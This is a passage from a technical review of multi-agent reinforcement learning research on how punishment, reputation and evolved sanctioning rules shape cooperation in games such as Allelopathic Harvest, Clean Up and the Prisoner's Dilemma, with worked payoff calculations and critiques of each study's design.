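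Nothing in this process favours the best rule. Some groups in Allelopathic Harvest ended up with mostly blue fields, although every agent would have been at least as well off with red or green. On the scale in the table, an all-blue field yields a third less than an all-red or all-green one, but more than twice as much as an even mix, so the blue rule is worse than the other rules but better than no rule.

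Punishment is only part of the reason a bad rule can last, because a field that is already all one colour can stay that way without enforcement. An agent that replants a few blue plants in its favourite colour gains very little, since a rare colour ripens slowly. Köster, McKee and colleagues placed agents with different tastes in fields that were already entirely yellow, and the agents learned to leave the fields as they were, without planting or zapping. Even when every agent preferred red, the population made no strong attempt to replace the yellow.

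In the games with the Classifier Norm Model, however, the field returns to an even mix at the start of every episode, so the agents have to replant it each time. The threat of zaps can keep them working towards the same colour. Vinitsky and colleagues also stop the classifiers from learning partway through training, which protects whatever rule has emerged. If a group is punishing agents for not planting blue at that point, its classifiers cannot adjust when the group later starts punishing something else. The agents can still change how they plant and zap, but in Allelopathic Harvest they rarely did. Most of the change in planting came in the first 100 million of 500 million steps. After that, one group fell back into full free-riding and a few others shifted slightly.

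Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games the method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair rules. They consider this realistic in a model of human societies, which have many such rules. However, it is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to use the method to make machines cooperate.

### Why the classifiers have to stop learning

Vinitsky and colleagues chose when to freeze the classifiers by training a group without a freeze and noting when accuracy passed 90 percent. They settled on 50 million steps for Clean Up with Startup Problem. For Allelopathic Harvest, the main text gives the same figure but the appendix gives 100 million.

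They then ran Clean Up with Startup Problem ten times without the freeze. Collective return rose sharply and then quickly fell. The researchers could not establish why, but they offered two possible explanations.

One is that agents may stop free-riding faster than they stop punishing. Some zaps are random exploration, and once nearly everyone cleans, most of these random zaps hit cleaners. The classifiers may then learn to predict that the group disapproves of cleaning. A made-up example shows how this could happen even if agents are still five times as likely to zap a free-rider as a cleaner. Each row covers 10,000 sanctioning opportunities, and the classifier outputs are the best possible under balanced training.

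| Stage | Opportunities to zap cleaners | Cleaners zapped (2%) | Output for cleaners | Opportunities to zap free-riders | Free-riders zapped (10%) | Output for free-riders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 5,000 | 100 | 0.24 | 5,000 | 500 | 0.64 |
| Late | 9,900 | 198 | 0.49 | 100 | 10 | 0.84 |

In the late stage, the output for cleaners is just below 0.5, although agents treat cleaners exactly as they did before. Cleaners now make up almost the whole group, so the rate at which they get zapped is almost the average rate. A little noise can push the output over 0.5, and agents then start to earn a reward for zapping cleaners.

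The other explanation is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned from examples it no longer sees. If punishment eliminates free-riding, the records contain no more free-riders, and the classifiers may stop predicting that the group disapproves of free-riding. Free-riding can then return unpunished. Freezing the classifiers prevents both problems, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them. Researchers could try to tell them apart by continuing to train the classifiers on a mixture of new and old records, which should reduce forgetting.

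Either way, a successful rule removes the evidence that agents need to keep learning it. Li and colleagues explain that in NormGym, the simulated community with hidden rules, at least one background agent breaks the rule during each learning period so that the newcomer always has a violation to observe. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents infer explicit rules from one another's behaviour and sustain them without sanctions. The paper distinguishes the role of sanctions as evidence that a norm exists from their role in motivating agents to comply with it. The Classifier Norm Model relies on zaps for both, so its classifiers lose their source of information when agents no longer need to zap free-riders.

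In the same game, Vinitsky and colleagues also tested agents that learned only from the sanctions they observed themselves. Over ten runs, these groups earned more than ordinary learners but less than groups with public records. Each classifier had far fewer examples, which may have made the norm noisier. In another ten runs, the researchers set both α and β to 0.9, and returns fell slightly but stayed above those of ordinary learners. At that setting, an agent can profit from a zap that goes against its classifier's prediction if the zap wins it an extra apple.

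### Punishing everything in the Coin Game

Tang and colleagues tested the Classifier Norm Model in the Coin Game in 2026 as a comparison for their own method. In this game, two agents collect coins on a 5-by-5 map, and each coin has one agent's colour. An agent gets 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Over five runs, both agents came to punish every action the other took. They pursued only the intrinsic reward for punishing and never learned to collect coins, so their total reward from the game was very low.

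The design makes this possible because an agent earns α for every punishment its classifier agrees with and nothing for holding back. When α is 1, as in Clean Up with Startup Problem, each such punishment earns as much as a coin, and the agent doesn't have to search for a coin to get it. The unbalanced form of the loss can also make the process self-sustaining. Once agents punish at more than half of all opportunities regardless of what the target does, the classifier predicts disapproval with a probability above 0.5 in every situation, so every further punishment earns α. In a group of two, about half the records an agent learns from are its own.

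The original games limit this process because agents have to wait between zaps and a frozen agent presumably cannot zap back. Balanced training also limits it, because a well-trained classifier then labels zaps as approved only in situations where they are more common than average, which cannot be true of every situation.

Tang and colleagues do not report whether their version included any of these limits, what values they used for α and β, or whether they froze the classifiers. They set both the fee and the fine for punishment at 1.1 in the Coin Game. If that fee applied to the agents with the Classifier Norm Model, α must have been above 1.1 for constant punishment to be worthwhile. Both original games used a lower value. The Coin Game, as they describe it, also lacks the colour changes that show what an agent has recently done. Vinitsky and colleagues had warned that their classifier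 needs a visible cue of this kind.

It is unclear which method Tang and colleagues tested. For the Classifier Norm Model, they cite Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, where all agents follow one shared table of sanctions and none learns a classifier. Tang and colleagues' description of the model mentions group consensus and intrinsic rewards for punishing, which fits the method of Vinitsky and colleagues better.

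The Coin Game result is therefore weak evidence against the Classifier Norm Model as its designers built it. It is stronger evidence that the method is fragile when others apply it to a new game, because the designers adjusted the intrinsic rewards and the freeze for each of their own games. The method also failed to produce cooperation in the three other grid-world games that Tang and colleagues tried, with groups of 4 or 12 agents. They describe the collapse into punishing everything only in the Coin Game.

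## Direct and third-party punishment compared, with reputation and partner choice

In the foraging game and the Classifier Norm Model, agents received a reward for punishing the right targets. A good reputation might replace that reward if others prefer partners who punish defectors, because better partners could make up for the points lost by punishing. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) tested this idea with learning agents in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*. When agents lost a net 3 points for punishing a defector, no population learned to punish or to cooperate, even with public reputations and a free choice of partners. When they gained a net 2 points, every population learned both.

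### A simpler game

The agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma instead of moving around a grid world. They don't have to find apples or aim a beam, which makes it easier to isolate who punishes and who pays. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, an earlier version of the study, give these payoffs for one round:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
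| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 1 |

Each population has five agents and trains for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. At the start of an episode, every agent gets a partner for all ten rounds. In some conditions the simulation assigns partners at random, and in others each agent picks one after seeing everyone's reputation. A chosen agent cannot refuse, and if several agents pick it, it plays ten rounds with each. In every round, the pairs play the dilemma, and then a punishment stage follows.

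In direct punishment, the two partners decide whether to punish each other. In third-party punishment, the simulation picks two outsiders at random, and each decides whether to punish one of the players. Some populations use both kinds. The researchers tested these three setups with and without partner choice, and ran each of the six conditions 20 times.

Punishing always means that the punisher loses 10 and the target loses 3. If the target defected, the punisher also receives less than 10 in one scheme and more than 10 in the other.

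| | Target defected, loss-making scheme | Target defected, profitable scheme | Target cooperated, either scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Punisher's fee | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Payment to the punisher | +7 | +12 | 0 |
| Punisher's net result | −3 | +2 | −10 |
| Target's loss | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Change in the group's total | −6 | −1 | −13 |

The foraging game inspired the profitable scheme, but in that game the punisher gained only as much as the target lost. Under the profitable scheme, the target loses 3 and the punisher gains 12, so most of the punisher's gain comes from outside the group.

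An agent's reputation is a running total that everyone can see. It rises by 1 when the agent cooperates and falls by 1 when it defects. Punishing a defector adds 2, and punishing a cooperator subtracts 3. Old actions count as much as recent ones.

Each agent has up to three deep Q-networks, one each for choosing partners, playing and punishing. The punishing network takes as input only the two moves in the game it evaluates. The playing network takes both partners' previous moves and, in conditions with third-party punishment, their reputations too.

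### Why reputation did not repay the punishers

In theory, punishers benefit overall if their improved reputation gains them more than they lose by punishing, which may be possible in this game. An extra partner is worth 30 points over an episode if both agents cooperate throughout. Punishing a defector loses the punisher a net 3 points, so it would raise the punisher's expected score if it increased the chance of gaining such a partner by more than 10 percentage points. However, several features of the experiment make this benefit hard to obtain or learn about.

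Popularity is worth much less when few others cooperate. Among defectors, an extra partner brings 10 points per episode to an agent that also defects and nothing to one that cooperates. A good reputation therefore brings a large reward only once cooperation has spread, but punishers would need that reward earlier, while they are still trying to establish cooperation.

The reputation score also mixes two kinds of behaviour. The table shows how much the score changes in a round with one game and one decision about punishing.

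| | Punishes a defector | Does not punish | Punishes a cooperator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates in its own game | +3 | +1 | −2 |
| Agent defects in its own game | +1 | −1 | −4 |

A defector that punishes another defector gains as much reputation as a cooperator that punishes nobody, so an agent looking for a cooperative partner can't tell them apart by their scores. It also has little reason to seek out punishers. These agents learn to punish and to play with separate networks, so one that punishes defectors isn't necessarily a good partner. In people, by contrast, accepting a loss to punish a cheat may be a sign of a trustworthy character.

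Timing adds to the problem because the fee is due immediately, but agents choose partners only at the start of an episode, so a better reputation cannot bring in a new partner until the next one. At the study's discount factor of 0.9, a point earned ten rounds later is worth about 0.35 now. The punishing network also doesn't receive reputations as input, which makes it harder to learn the link between punishing and later popularity. Dasgupta and Musolesi left reputations out because populations ended up defecting when the network received them. The 2023 version already used the same inputs and learning settings but had only the profitable scheme, so the researchers seem to have tested the loss-making scheme with a design they had chosen for the profitable one.

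In the experiment, punishers did not recoup their spending through reputation, but only one price and one way of scoring were tested. The experiment did not test reputational gains above 2 points, a separate score for punishing, or payments between 7 and 12, at which punishers would come closer to breaking even.

The punishers also did not learn to benefit from deterrence. The playing network receives no information about whether the agent was just punished, so a target's behaviour can change only as its network trains. An independent learner has difficulty attributing this slow change to its own earlier punishing.

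Agents can learn to punish at a loss if their algorithm accounts for how punishment changes others' later behaviour. 't Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré (2008), in *Foresighted policy gradient reinforcement learning*, studied a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which punishers paid a fee and received no payment. Ordinary short-sighted learners did poorly, but agents that estimated punishment's later effects learned to punish despite the fee and sustained cooperation in groups of more than 250. In most versions of the game, however, agents could punish only defectors, so they did not have to learn whom to punish.

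### The six conditions under the profitable scheme

All the populations learned to cooperate when punishing defectors was profitable, but they differed in how quickly they learned and in their total reward, which includes fees, fines and payments. Dasgupta and Musolesi report most of these differences only in graphs.

| Who punishes | Partners | Final cooperation | Speed | Final total reward | Misdirected punishment at the end |
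| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | Random | Lowest, with small swings | Slow | Second highest | Almost none |
| Direct | Chosen | Slightly higher, about 90% | Slow | Highest | Almost none |
| Third-party | Random | Higher than with direct punishment | Fast | Lower than with direct punishment | Persists |
| Third-party | Chosen | Higher than with direct punishment | Slightly less fast | Lower than with direct punishment | Persists |
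| Both | Random | Highest | Fastest | Lowest | Persists |
| Both | Chosen | Highest | Slightly less fast | Lowest | Persists |

A short calculation helps to explain the speed of the populations with both kinds of punishment. Defecting gains an agent 1 point, and each punishment costs it 3. If others punish defectors with probability q and cooperators with probability p, cooperating is better in that round when

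3(q − p) > 1,

so the two probabilities must differ by more than one-third. With both kinds of punishment, two agents judge each player, and a difference of one-sixth is enough. Punishers can therefore be less accurate and still make defection unprofitable. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest instead that more frequent punishment makes the rule easier to learn, which could also be true.

The populations that cooperated most did not earn the most, because each misdirected punishment removes 13 points from the group. Two cooperators together earn only 6 points in a round, and if one of them defects instead, their total falls by only 2. A group can therefore earn more by tolerating some defection than by eliminating it with careless punishment.

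Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that direct punishment, particularly with partner choice, is best for overall welfare. That ranking depends on the payoffs they chose. If a punisher lost less than 10 for punishing a cooperator, the groups with third-party punishment would lose less to misdirected punishments. A correct punishment lowers the group's total by only 1 because a payment of 12 comes from outside the group. If the group had to fund that payment itself, a correct punishment would lower the total by 13, as much as a misdirected one.

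The playing networks received reputations as input in the third-party conditions but not in the direct ones, because the researchers gave each kind of punishment the inputs that worked best for it. Some of the difference in cooperation could therefore come from this extra information rather than from who does the punishing.

Under the profitable scheme, agents with a choice of partners learned to pick cooperators nearly every time. Partner choice slightly raised cooperation in populations with direct punishment, but slowed its growth in populations without it. In populations with both direct and third-party punishment, agents more often chose partners that had punished defectors as third parties than partners that had punished them directly. Both kinds of punishment add the same 2 points to a reputation, so agents could not see which kind a potential partner had used. Dasgupta and Musolesi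 nevertheless infer from these choices that agents value third-party punishers more.

With partner choice, cooperation emerged at similar rates in groups of 5 to 30 agents, though larger groups cooperated slightly more under third-party punishment.

### Direct punishment over the course of training

Direct punishers began by punishing many cooperators, partly because the networks learn by trying some actions at random. At the start of training, the punishing network chose at random in 89 percent of decisions. Even if it chose correctly in all the others, it would punish defectors only 11 percentage points more often than cooperators, well short of the one-third difference needed to make cooperating worthwhile. As in the foraging game, careless punishing also reduces the punisher's own reward. In this game, punishers lose reward unless more than five-sixths of their targets are defectors.

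The share of punishments that hit defectors began to rise around episode 140. Defection was still common, so agents had many chances to learn that punishing it was profitable. By about episode 265, they punished almost no one but defectors. Cooperation rose sharply only around episode 350, and by episode 475 these populations punished less than any of the others. These episode numbers are approximate because the curves are averages over 100 episodes and 20 runs. The foraging agents went through the same sequence.

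Third-party punishers were more accurate than direct punishers from early on, and their populations cooperated sooner. The reason is unclear. Both kinds of punisher see the same two moves and receive the same rewards, so the difference may come from how the players behaved.

After episode 750, populations with direct punishment and random partners went through small cycles. Cooperation rose and punishment fell, then free-riding increased and punishment rose again. The payment helps keep these cycles small, because punishing becomes profitable again when defection returns. The cycles in individual runs could be larger than they appear in the published curves, which average 20 runs, because swings that happen at different times cancel out.

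The cycles did not appear when agents chose their partners, and Dasgupta and Musolesi infer that partner choice has a smoothing effect. An agent that returns to defecting risks losing partners as well as paying fines, which might discourage it sooner. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

The study attributes the lower final cooperation under direct punishment to how little punishment remained. But deterrence depends on how likely a defector is to be punished, not on the total number of punishments. A group with few defectors needs few punishments even if it punishes every defection. The study reports what share of punishments hit defectors, but not what share of defections were punished. If cooperators were safe and defectors were still punished more than a third of the time, defecting would have been the worse choice. The agents that kept defecting either were punished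 less often than that or had failed to learn from it.

### Random punishment that never stops

The punishing network's rate of random choice falls during training, but never below 0.2. Random choices are split evenly between punishing and not punishing, so even a perfectly trained agent would punish 10 percent of the cooperators it judged and spare 10 percent of the defectors. The table shows the consequences for 1,000 decisions.

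| Cooperation rate | Cooperators punished | Defectors punished | Share of punishments that hit defectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50 | 450 | 90% |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 98% | 98 | 18 | 16% |

In the third-party conditions, a growing share of punishments hit cooperators as cooperation spread. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation rose too quickly for agents to see enough defectors to learn whom to punish. The table shows the same shift even without a failure to learn.

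Random punishment could also account for much of the lost reward. At 98 percent cooperation, misdirected punishment would remove about 2.5 of the 6 points that two cooperators earn per game, or about 5 points with both kinds of punishment. Results from the loss-making scheme are further evidence that random punishment continued. No population learned to punish under that scheme, but those with both kinds of punishment still earned the least at the end, which the researchers attribute to punishment occurring twice.

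However, the direct punishers had the same minimum rate of 0.2. With about 90 percent cooperation, roughly half of their punishments should have hit cooperators, but the study reports that almost none did. The minimum rate and this result cannot both be right if the setting works in the usual way and the measure counts random choices. The study does not address the discrepancy.

The minimum rate is therefore enough to explain the misdirected punishment that remained under third-party punishment, but not why direct punishment had none. This matters for the ranking by total reward because the advantage of direct punishment comes largely from avoiding such mistakes. Researchers could test this explanation by switching off random choices at the end of training and recording whom each kind of punisher still punishes. If third-party punishers then spared cooperators, the higher rate of cooperation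 under third-party punishment might also give it the higher total reward.

### Reputation and partner choice without fines

Two studies from 2026 suggest that reputation and partner choice can support more cooperation than they did under the loss-making scheme. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, by Leung, Turrini and colleagues, used the same payoffs but had no punishment stage. Its 30 agents chose partners every round, based on the most recent move they knew of for each candidate. One randomly chosen observer watched each game. After about 17,000 episodes, more than 90 percent of games ended in mutual cooperation. When agents knew only how others had treated them personally, exploitation became the most common outcome.

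The agents that came to dominate played tit-for-tat, copying the partner's last known move. Refusing to cooperate with a defector cuts the defector's payoff from 4 to 1, a loss of 3 points, the same as the fine in Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment. But the agent that refuses gets 1 point instead of 0, so it gains immediately. Refusing is therefore not costly punishment, and it avoids the second-order free-rider problem because each agent protects itself by refusing.

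Cooperation developed slowly in Leung and colleagues' study. For the first 12,500 episodes, mutual cooperation was slightly less common than one agent exploiting the other. Dasgupta and Musolesi stopped at 2,000 episodes, after trials indicated that this was long enough for behaviour to settle. A population that is defecting at that point might still stop later, although the two studies' episodes are not directly comparable, and their agents differed in how often they chose partners and how heavily they discounted later rewards. When Leung and colleagues raised the rate of random choices from 0.01 to 0.05, mutual cooperation stayed below 80 percent, because more agents learned to cooperate unconditionally and defectors could exploit them.

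How a group assigns reputations may matter even more. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports early results from 500 Q-learners that met random partners for single games. Each agent had a good or bad reputation and could see its partner's. Under the Image Score rule, an agent earned a good reputation by cooperating and a bad one by defecting, regardless of its partner's reputation, and the population ended up defecting. Under Stern Judging, an agent earned a good reputation by cooperating with good partners and defecting against bad ones, and the population learned to cooperate. The learning algorithm also affected how readily cooperation emerged.

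The part of Dasgupta and Musolesi's score that covers play resembles Image Score. An agent loses a point of reputation for refusing to cooperate with a known defector, so the score discourages the penalty that least reduces the punisher's own payoff. It does reward agents for imposing the costly fine, but not enough to make them use it. Neither 2026 study gave agents a costly fine, so it remains untested whether a better scoring rule would lead them to use one.

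## Sanctioning rules selected by evolution

Agents that have to learn whom to punish can choose the wrong targets or leave punishment to others. In *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2023) instead use an evolutionary search to select a table of sanctions that every agent must carry out. The agents learn only which role to take on in the group.

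### Two games about roles

The agents occupy a 10-by-10 grid whose edges wrap around, so each has eight neighbours. Each agent keeps a running estimate of what each role earns. At every step, it usually picks the role with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another.

Settlement maintenance resembles Cleanup because it needs unpaid work. Cleaners and soldiers earn nothing, but without a cleaner nearby, waste builds up and reduces an agent's earnings, and without a soldier nearby, an attack can reduce them to zero. Foragers collect food alone. Hunters can earn more, up to 6 per step, but only if at least five agents in a neighbourhood hunt at once.

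Common pasture is closer to Harvest. Greedy herders take more grass at a time than considerate herders, while workers earn nothing but make the grass in their own cell grow faster. If a cell holds D units of grass and has room for K, the grass grows at a rate of

(natural rate + worker's rate) × (1 − D/K) × D.

A bare cell never recovers. Without sanctions, all the agents in the first game become foragers, and those in the second become greedy herders and soon strip the pasture.

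### How the table changes rewards

Each entry in the table tells agents in one role what to do to neighbours in another. A positive entry is a gift from the agent to its neighbour. A negative entry is an amount that the agent takes from its neighbour and keeps. An agent's reward for the step is therefore

own earnings + gifts received + amounts taken from neighbours − gifts made − amounts neighbours take.

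The reward cannot fall below zero, so an agent with nothing can neither give nor lose anything. Sanctions leave the group's total reward unchanged, unlike the fines in Harvest. An agent that punishes gives up nothing and gains whatever the target loses, so this is not costly punishment, although giving is costly to the giver.

The search starts from a table with random values between −6 and 6. It repeatedly changes some values, adds a rule or deletes one, lets a group learn its roles under the new table, and keeps the table if it has a higher score than the old one:

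score = average payoff − λ × number of rules.

The main results use a λ of 0.2, so a rule is worth keeping only if it raises the average payoff by more than 0.2. Yaman and colleagues justify this penalty by arguing that children and newcomers learn simple norms more easily. They also ran the search with λ at 0, 0.05 and 0.1.

### One table at work

In one version of settlement maintenance, waste can take up to 3.2 from an agent's earnings, and an unprotected agent has a 50 percent chance of losing everything to an attack at each step. One table that evolved there has three rules, which apply to each pair of neighbours at every step:

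- Hunters take 2.28 from foragers.
- Hunters give 0.57 to cleaners.
- Hunters give 0.42 to soldiers.

The first rule helps the group start hunting. A lone hunter cannot hunt successfully, but it can take up to 2.28 from each of eight foraging neighbours. As more agents hunt, foraging stops being worthwhile, because three neighbouring hunters can together take 6.84 from a forager, more than even a successful hunter earns. The punishment stops once no foragers are left.

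The other two rules reward cleaning and defence. The figures below are calculated from the rules and are not results from the study. The calculation assumes that hunting earns 6, that waste has fully built up wherever nobody cleans, and that the neighbouring hunters are protected.

| Agent's role | Its eight neighbours | Reward for staying in the role | Reward for hunting instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
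| Cleaner | 7 hunters, 1 soldier | 3.99 | 2.38 |
| Cleaner | 6 hunters, 1 soldier, 1 cleaner | 3.42 | 5.01 |
| Soldier | 7 hunters, 1 cleaner | 2.94 | 2.72 |
| Soldier | 6 hunters, 1 cleaner, 1 soldier | 2.52 | 5.01 |

The only cleaner in a neighbourhood gets 0.57 from each of seven hunters, or 3.99. If it hunted instead, it would lose 3.2 of its 6 to waste and owe the soldier 0.42, leaving 2.38. A second cleaner would earn more by hunting, because the first already keeps the area clean. The same is true of a second soldier, so a neighbourhood should end up with about one of each. This fits the maps reported by Yaman and colleagues, in which the agents that help their neighbours are spread out with little overlap.

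The roles remain unequal. In this example, a hunter with one cleaner and one soldier nearby keeps 5.01, while the soldier gets 2.94. Yaman and colleagues note that agents settle into stable roles even though they can switch roles at every step, and suggest using the model to study social inequality.

### Results in ten environments

Yaman and colleagues ran the search 30 times in each of five environments per game. The table gives the results with λ at 0.2.

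| Environment | Settlement: maximum waste, chance of attack | Rules in evolved tables | Pasture: worker's growth rate, natural growth rate | Result in the pasture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | Grass cannot regrow; no rules survive |
| 2 | 6, 0 | About 2.5 | 0.5, 0 | Mostly considerate herders; typically 2 rules |
| 3 | 0, 1 | About 2.5 | 0, 0.5 | 4 of 30 searches succeed |
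| 4 | 3.2, 0.5 | About 3 | 0.27, 0.27 | 7 of 30 searches succeed |
| 5 | 6, 1 | About 3.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 rules in many runs |

In the first settlement environment, groups reached the maximum average payoff of 6 with a single rule that moved reward from foragers to hunters, either as a punishment in which hunters took it or as a gift from foragers. The amounts transferred were consistent across the ten tables that Yaman and colleagues list for the environment with waste but no attacks. Each hunter transferred between 0.57 and 0.64 to each neighbouring cleaner, sometimes as a gift and sometimes because the cleaner took it.

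In both games, groups with evolved tables came closest to a benchmark in which a separate search assigned every agent's role directly. Selfish groups did worst. Groups whose agents learned from their neighbours' average reward, or from an equal mix of that average and their own reward, fell in between.

The penalty on rules made little difference to welfare except in the third and fourth pasture environments, where most searches failed. The successful tables there had between three and six rules. If some of those rules help only in combination, a search that accepts only immediate improvements will tend to reject each one when it is tried alone, because each rule carries a penalty of 0.2. In the third environment, workers do not make the grass grow, but they benefit the group by not grazing. Several of the successful tables reward agents for being workers, and so for staying off the pasture.

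The tables are also tuned to the agents' learning rate. Those that evolved with a rate of 0.1 still worked at 0.01, though more slowly, but mostly did worse at 0.5. When the search used 0.5 from the start, it found tables that suited that rate.

### Agents that cannot refuse

The main objection to this model is that agents have to sanction according to the table, so they cannot become second-order free-riders by refusing or punish the wrong neighbour by mistake. Yaman and colleagues acknowledge that agents "do not decide on their own whether to sanction or not."

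The worked table shows that this assumption hides a free-rider problem. Suppose one of the seven hunters around a cleaner could stop paying. That hunter would save 0.57 per step, and the cleaner would still get 3.42 from the other six, more than it could earn by hunting. Each hunter would therefore gain by leaving the payment to the others. Taking from foragers is less of a problem, because the hunter profits from it.

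Yaman and colleagues answer that a *metanorm*, a norm that requires people to sanction as their group does, could make individuals comply. They note that other models include the same assumption, and cite laboratory experiments and ethnographic studies as evidence. They also argue that the table has to evolve at the level of the group, since individuals would not choose to take on unprofitable roles. But selection between groups works only if the groups are separate enough, and the model simulates one group at a time, so it tests which tables would help a group that enforced them, not whether such a group would last.

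Yaman and colleagues acknowledge that forced sanctioning can steer agents towards any behaviour. Their search guards against harmful rules by selecting for group payoff. The agents that learned norms from public sanctions had no such safeguard, so an accident could become a rule. A successful table of sanctioning rules can still include misdirected punishment. In one, hunters take 2.73 from each neighbouring cleaner, and the cleaners survive because the same table lets them take 5.29 from each hunter.

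### Third parties that can stop punishing

In a different model, the number of punishers can rise and fall. *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes two very large populations. Members of one play a public goods game in random groups of G. Each member of the other is a third party who oversees one player and decides before the game whether to punish that player for defecting.

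Suppose n players in the group cooperate by contributing c each, and the game multiplies the pot by r. If the fine is f and the punisher's fee is k, the payoffs are as follows.

| Player | Third party | Player's payoff | Third party's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates | Punisher | rcn/G − c | s₁ |
| Cooperates | Non-punisher | rcn/G − c | s₂ |
| Defects | Punisher | rcn/G − f | s₃ − k |
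| Defects | Non-punisher | rcn/G | s₄ |

Wang and colleagues call the four values of s *environmental feedback*. They represent how well punishers and non-punishers do in cooperative and uncooperative surroundings, and can be negative. Only the differences between them matter. Let a = s₁ − s₂ be the advantage of being a punisher when the player cooperates, and b = s₃ − s₄ − k the advantage when the player defects, after subtracting the fee k.

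The populations change by *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of selection in which a strategy spreads if it earns more than its population's average. If x is the share of players who cooperate, y is the share of third parties who punish, and g = c − rc/G is the gain from defecting, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(fy − g)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)[ax + b(1 − x)].

Cooperation spreads when the expected fine, fy, exceeds the gain from defecting. Punishing spreads when its average advantage across cooperators and defectors is positive.

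In the five-player game, where contributions of 1 are tripled, g is 0.4. With a fine of 1, cooperation spreads whenever more than 40 percent of third parties punish. The table uses advantages of 0.2 and −0.2, as Wang and colleagues do in their illustrations.

| Advantage with cooperators (a) | Advantage with defectors (b) | Outcome from a mixed start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Everyone cooperates and every third party punishes |
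| 0.2 | −0.2 | Either that or no cooperation and no punishment, depending on the start |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | Endless cycles around 50 percent cooperators and 40 percent punishers |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | No cooperation and no punishment |

The outcome in the second row depends on the starting shares because punishers profit among cooperators and lose among defectors. If 60 percent of players cooperate and 50 percent of third parties punish at the start, both shares grow to 100 percent. If the shares start at 40 and 30 percent, both shrink to zero.

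In the third row, punishers do well only when there are defectors to punish. Suppose 60 percent of third parties punish and half the players cooperate. Cooperation rises, which makes punishing unprofitable, so punishers decline. When they fall below 40 percent, defection returns, and once most players defect, punishing spreads again. The swings stay the same size, which depends on the initial shares of punishers and cooperators. Deep Q-learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma went through a similar sequence.

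Cooperation does not require every third party to punish. If a is 0 and b is positive, all players end up cooperating, and the mix of punishers and non-punishers then stops changing, with punishers above 40 percent in this example. In simulations of small populations, Wang and colleagues also found universal cooperation with punishment, outcomes that depended on the starting conditions, and oscillations.

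They conclude that environmental feedback "by itself" can produce punishment. This depends heavily on the feedback affecting punishers and non-punishers differently. If cooperative surroundings benefit all third parties equally, then s₁ = s₂ and s₃ = s₄, so a is 0 and b is −k. Punishers then do worse than non-punishers whenever anyone defects and never make up the difference, which is the second-order free-rider problem again. In the first and third rows, b is positive, so punishing a defector brings a net gain even after the fee. Punishment can spread despite a net loss from each act of punishing only in the second row, where punishers make up the loss when the players they oversee cooperate. The model doesn't explain where that private benefit comes from.

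Third parties in this model can decline to punish, but they never fine a cooperator. Wang and colleagues leave the punishment of cooperators to future work and note that earlier research found it could prevent cooperation and punishment from emerging together.

### Abrupt changes among Q-learners

The starting point can also decide the outcome when agents learn for themselves. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1.1 and the cooperator loses 0.1. In each round, every cooperator has a 20 percent chance of punishing all its defecting neighbours, and loses some of its own payoff for each one it punishes. The agents learn whether to cooperate, but the punishment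 rule is built in.

Without punishment, about 47 percent of agents cooperated. When the fee was low, cooperation rose gradually as the fine increased. With a fee of 0.4, cooperation fell almost to zero at fines up to 0.62 but was high at 0.63. When Zhao and colleagues set the fine at 1, raised the fee from 0 to 1 and then lowered it, cooperation at some fees depended on whether the fee was rising or falling. A group that had stopped cooperating did not recover as soon as the fee returned to a level at which it had cooperated before.

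A calculation for one round helps to explain this. It uses a fine of 1 and a fee of 0.525, at which some groups ended up cooperating and others did not.

| Cooperating neighbours | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 2.80 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 1.59 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 0 | −0.82 | 0 |

Cooperating is better only for agents with at least three cooperating neighbours. These agents pay few fees and would face several possible punishers if they defected. An isolated cooperator pays the most in fees and does little to deter the defectors around it. In the simulations, cooperation first declined, and then small clusters of cooperators either grew and merged or died out. The surviving agents learned to prefer cooperating when at least two agents, counting themselves and their neighbours, were cooperating. This threshold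 is lower than the calculated one, probably because Q-learning also counts later rewards.

Weak punishment with a high fee was therefore worse than none. Agents in this model cannot cooperate without sometimes punishing, so they can avoid the fee only by defecting. If they could cooperate without punishing, the fee would give them a reason to leave punishment to others (second-order free-riding) rather than to defect.

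## Punishment adjusted to whether it works

The cooperators in Zhao and colleagues' model punished a fifth of the time, whether or not their neighbours responded. Under Tang and colleagues' method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, an agent fines worse actions more heavily, and it fines another agent less often if that agent's defection has not fallen. The agents learn how to play and which actions to treat as defection, but a formula determines when they punish.

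### Finding the actions that hurt

Each agent has a second network, the defection predictor, for judging the others. When agent i judges agent j, the predictor takes in what i observes and what the remaining agents did, and gives a probability σ(a) to each action a that j could take. Training adjusts these probabilities to maximise

E[ −rᵢ + βH(σ) ],

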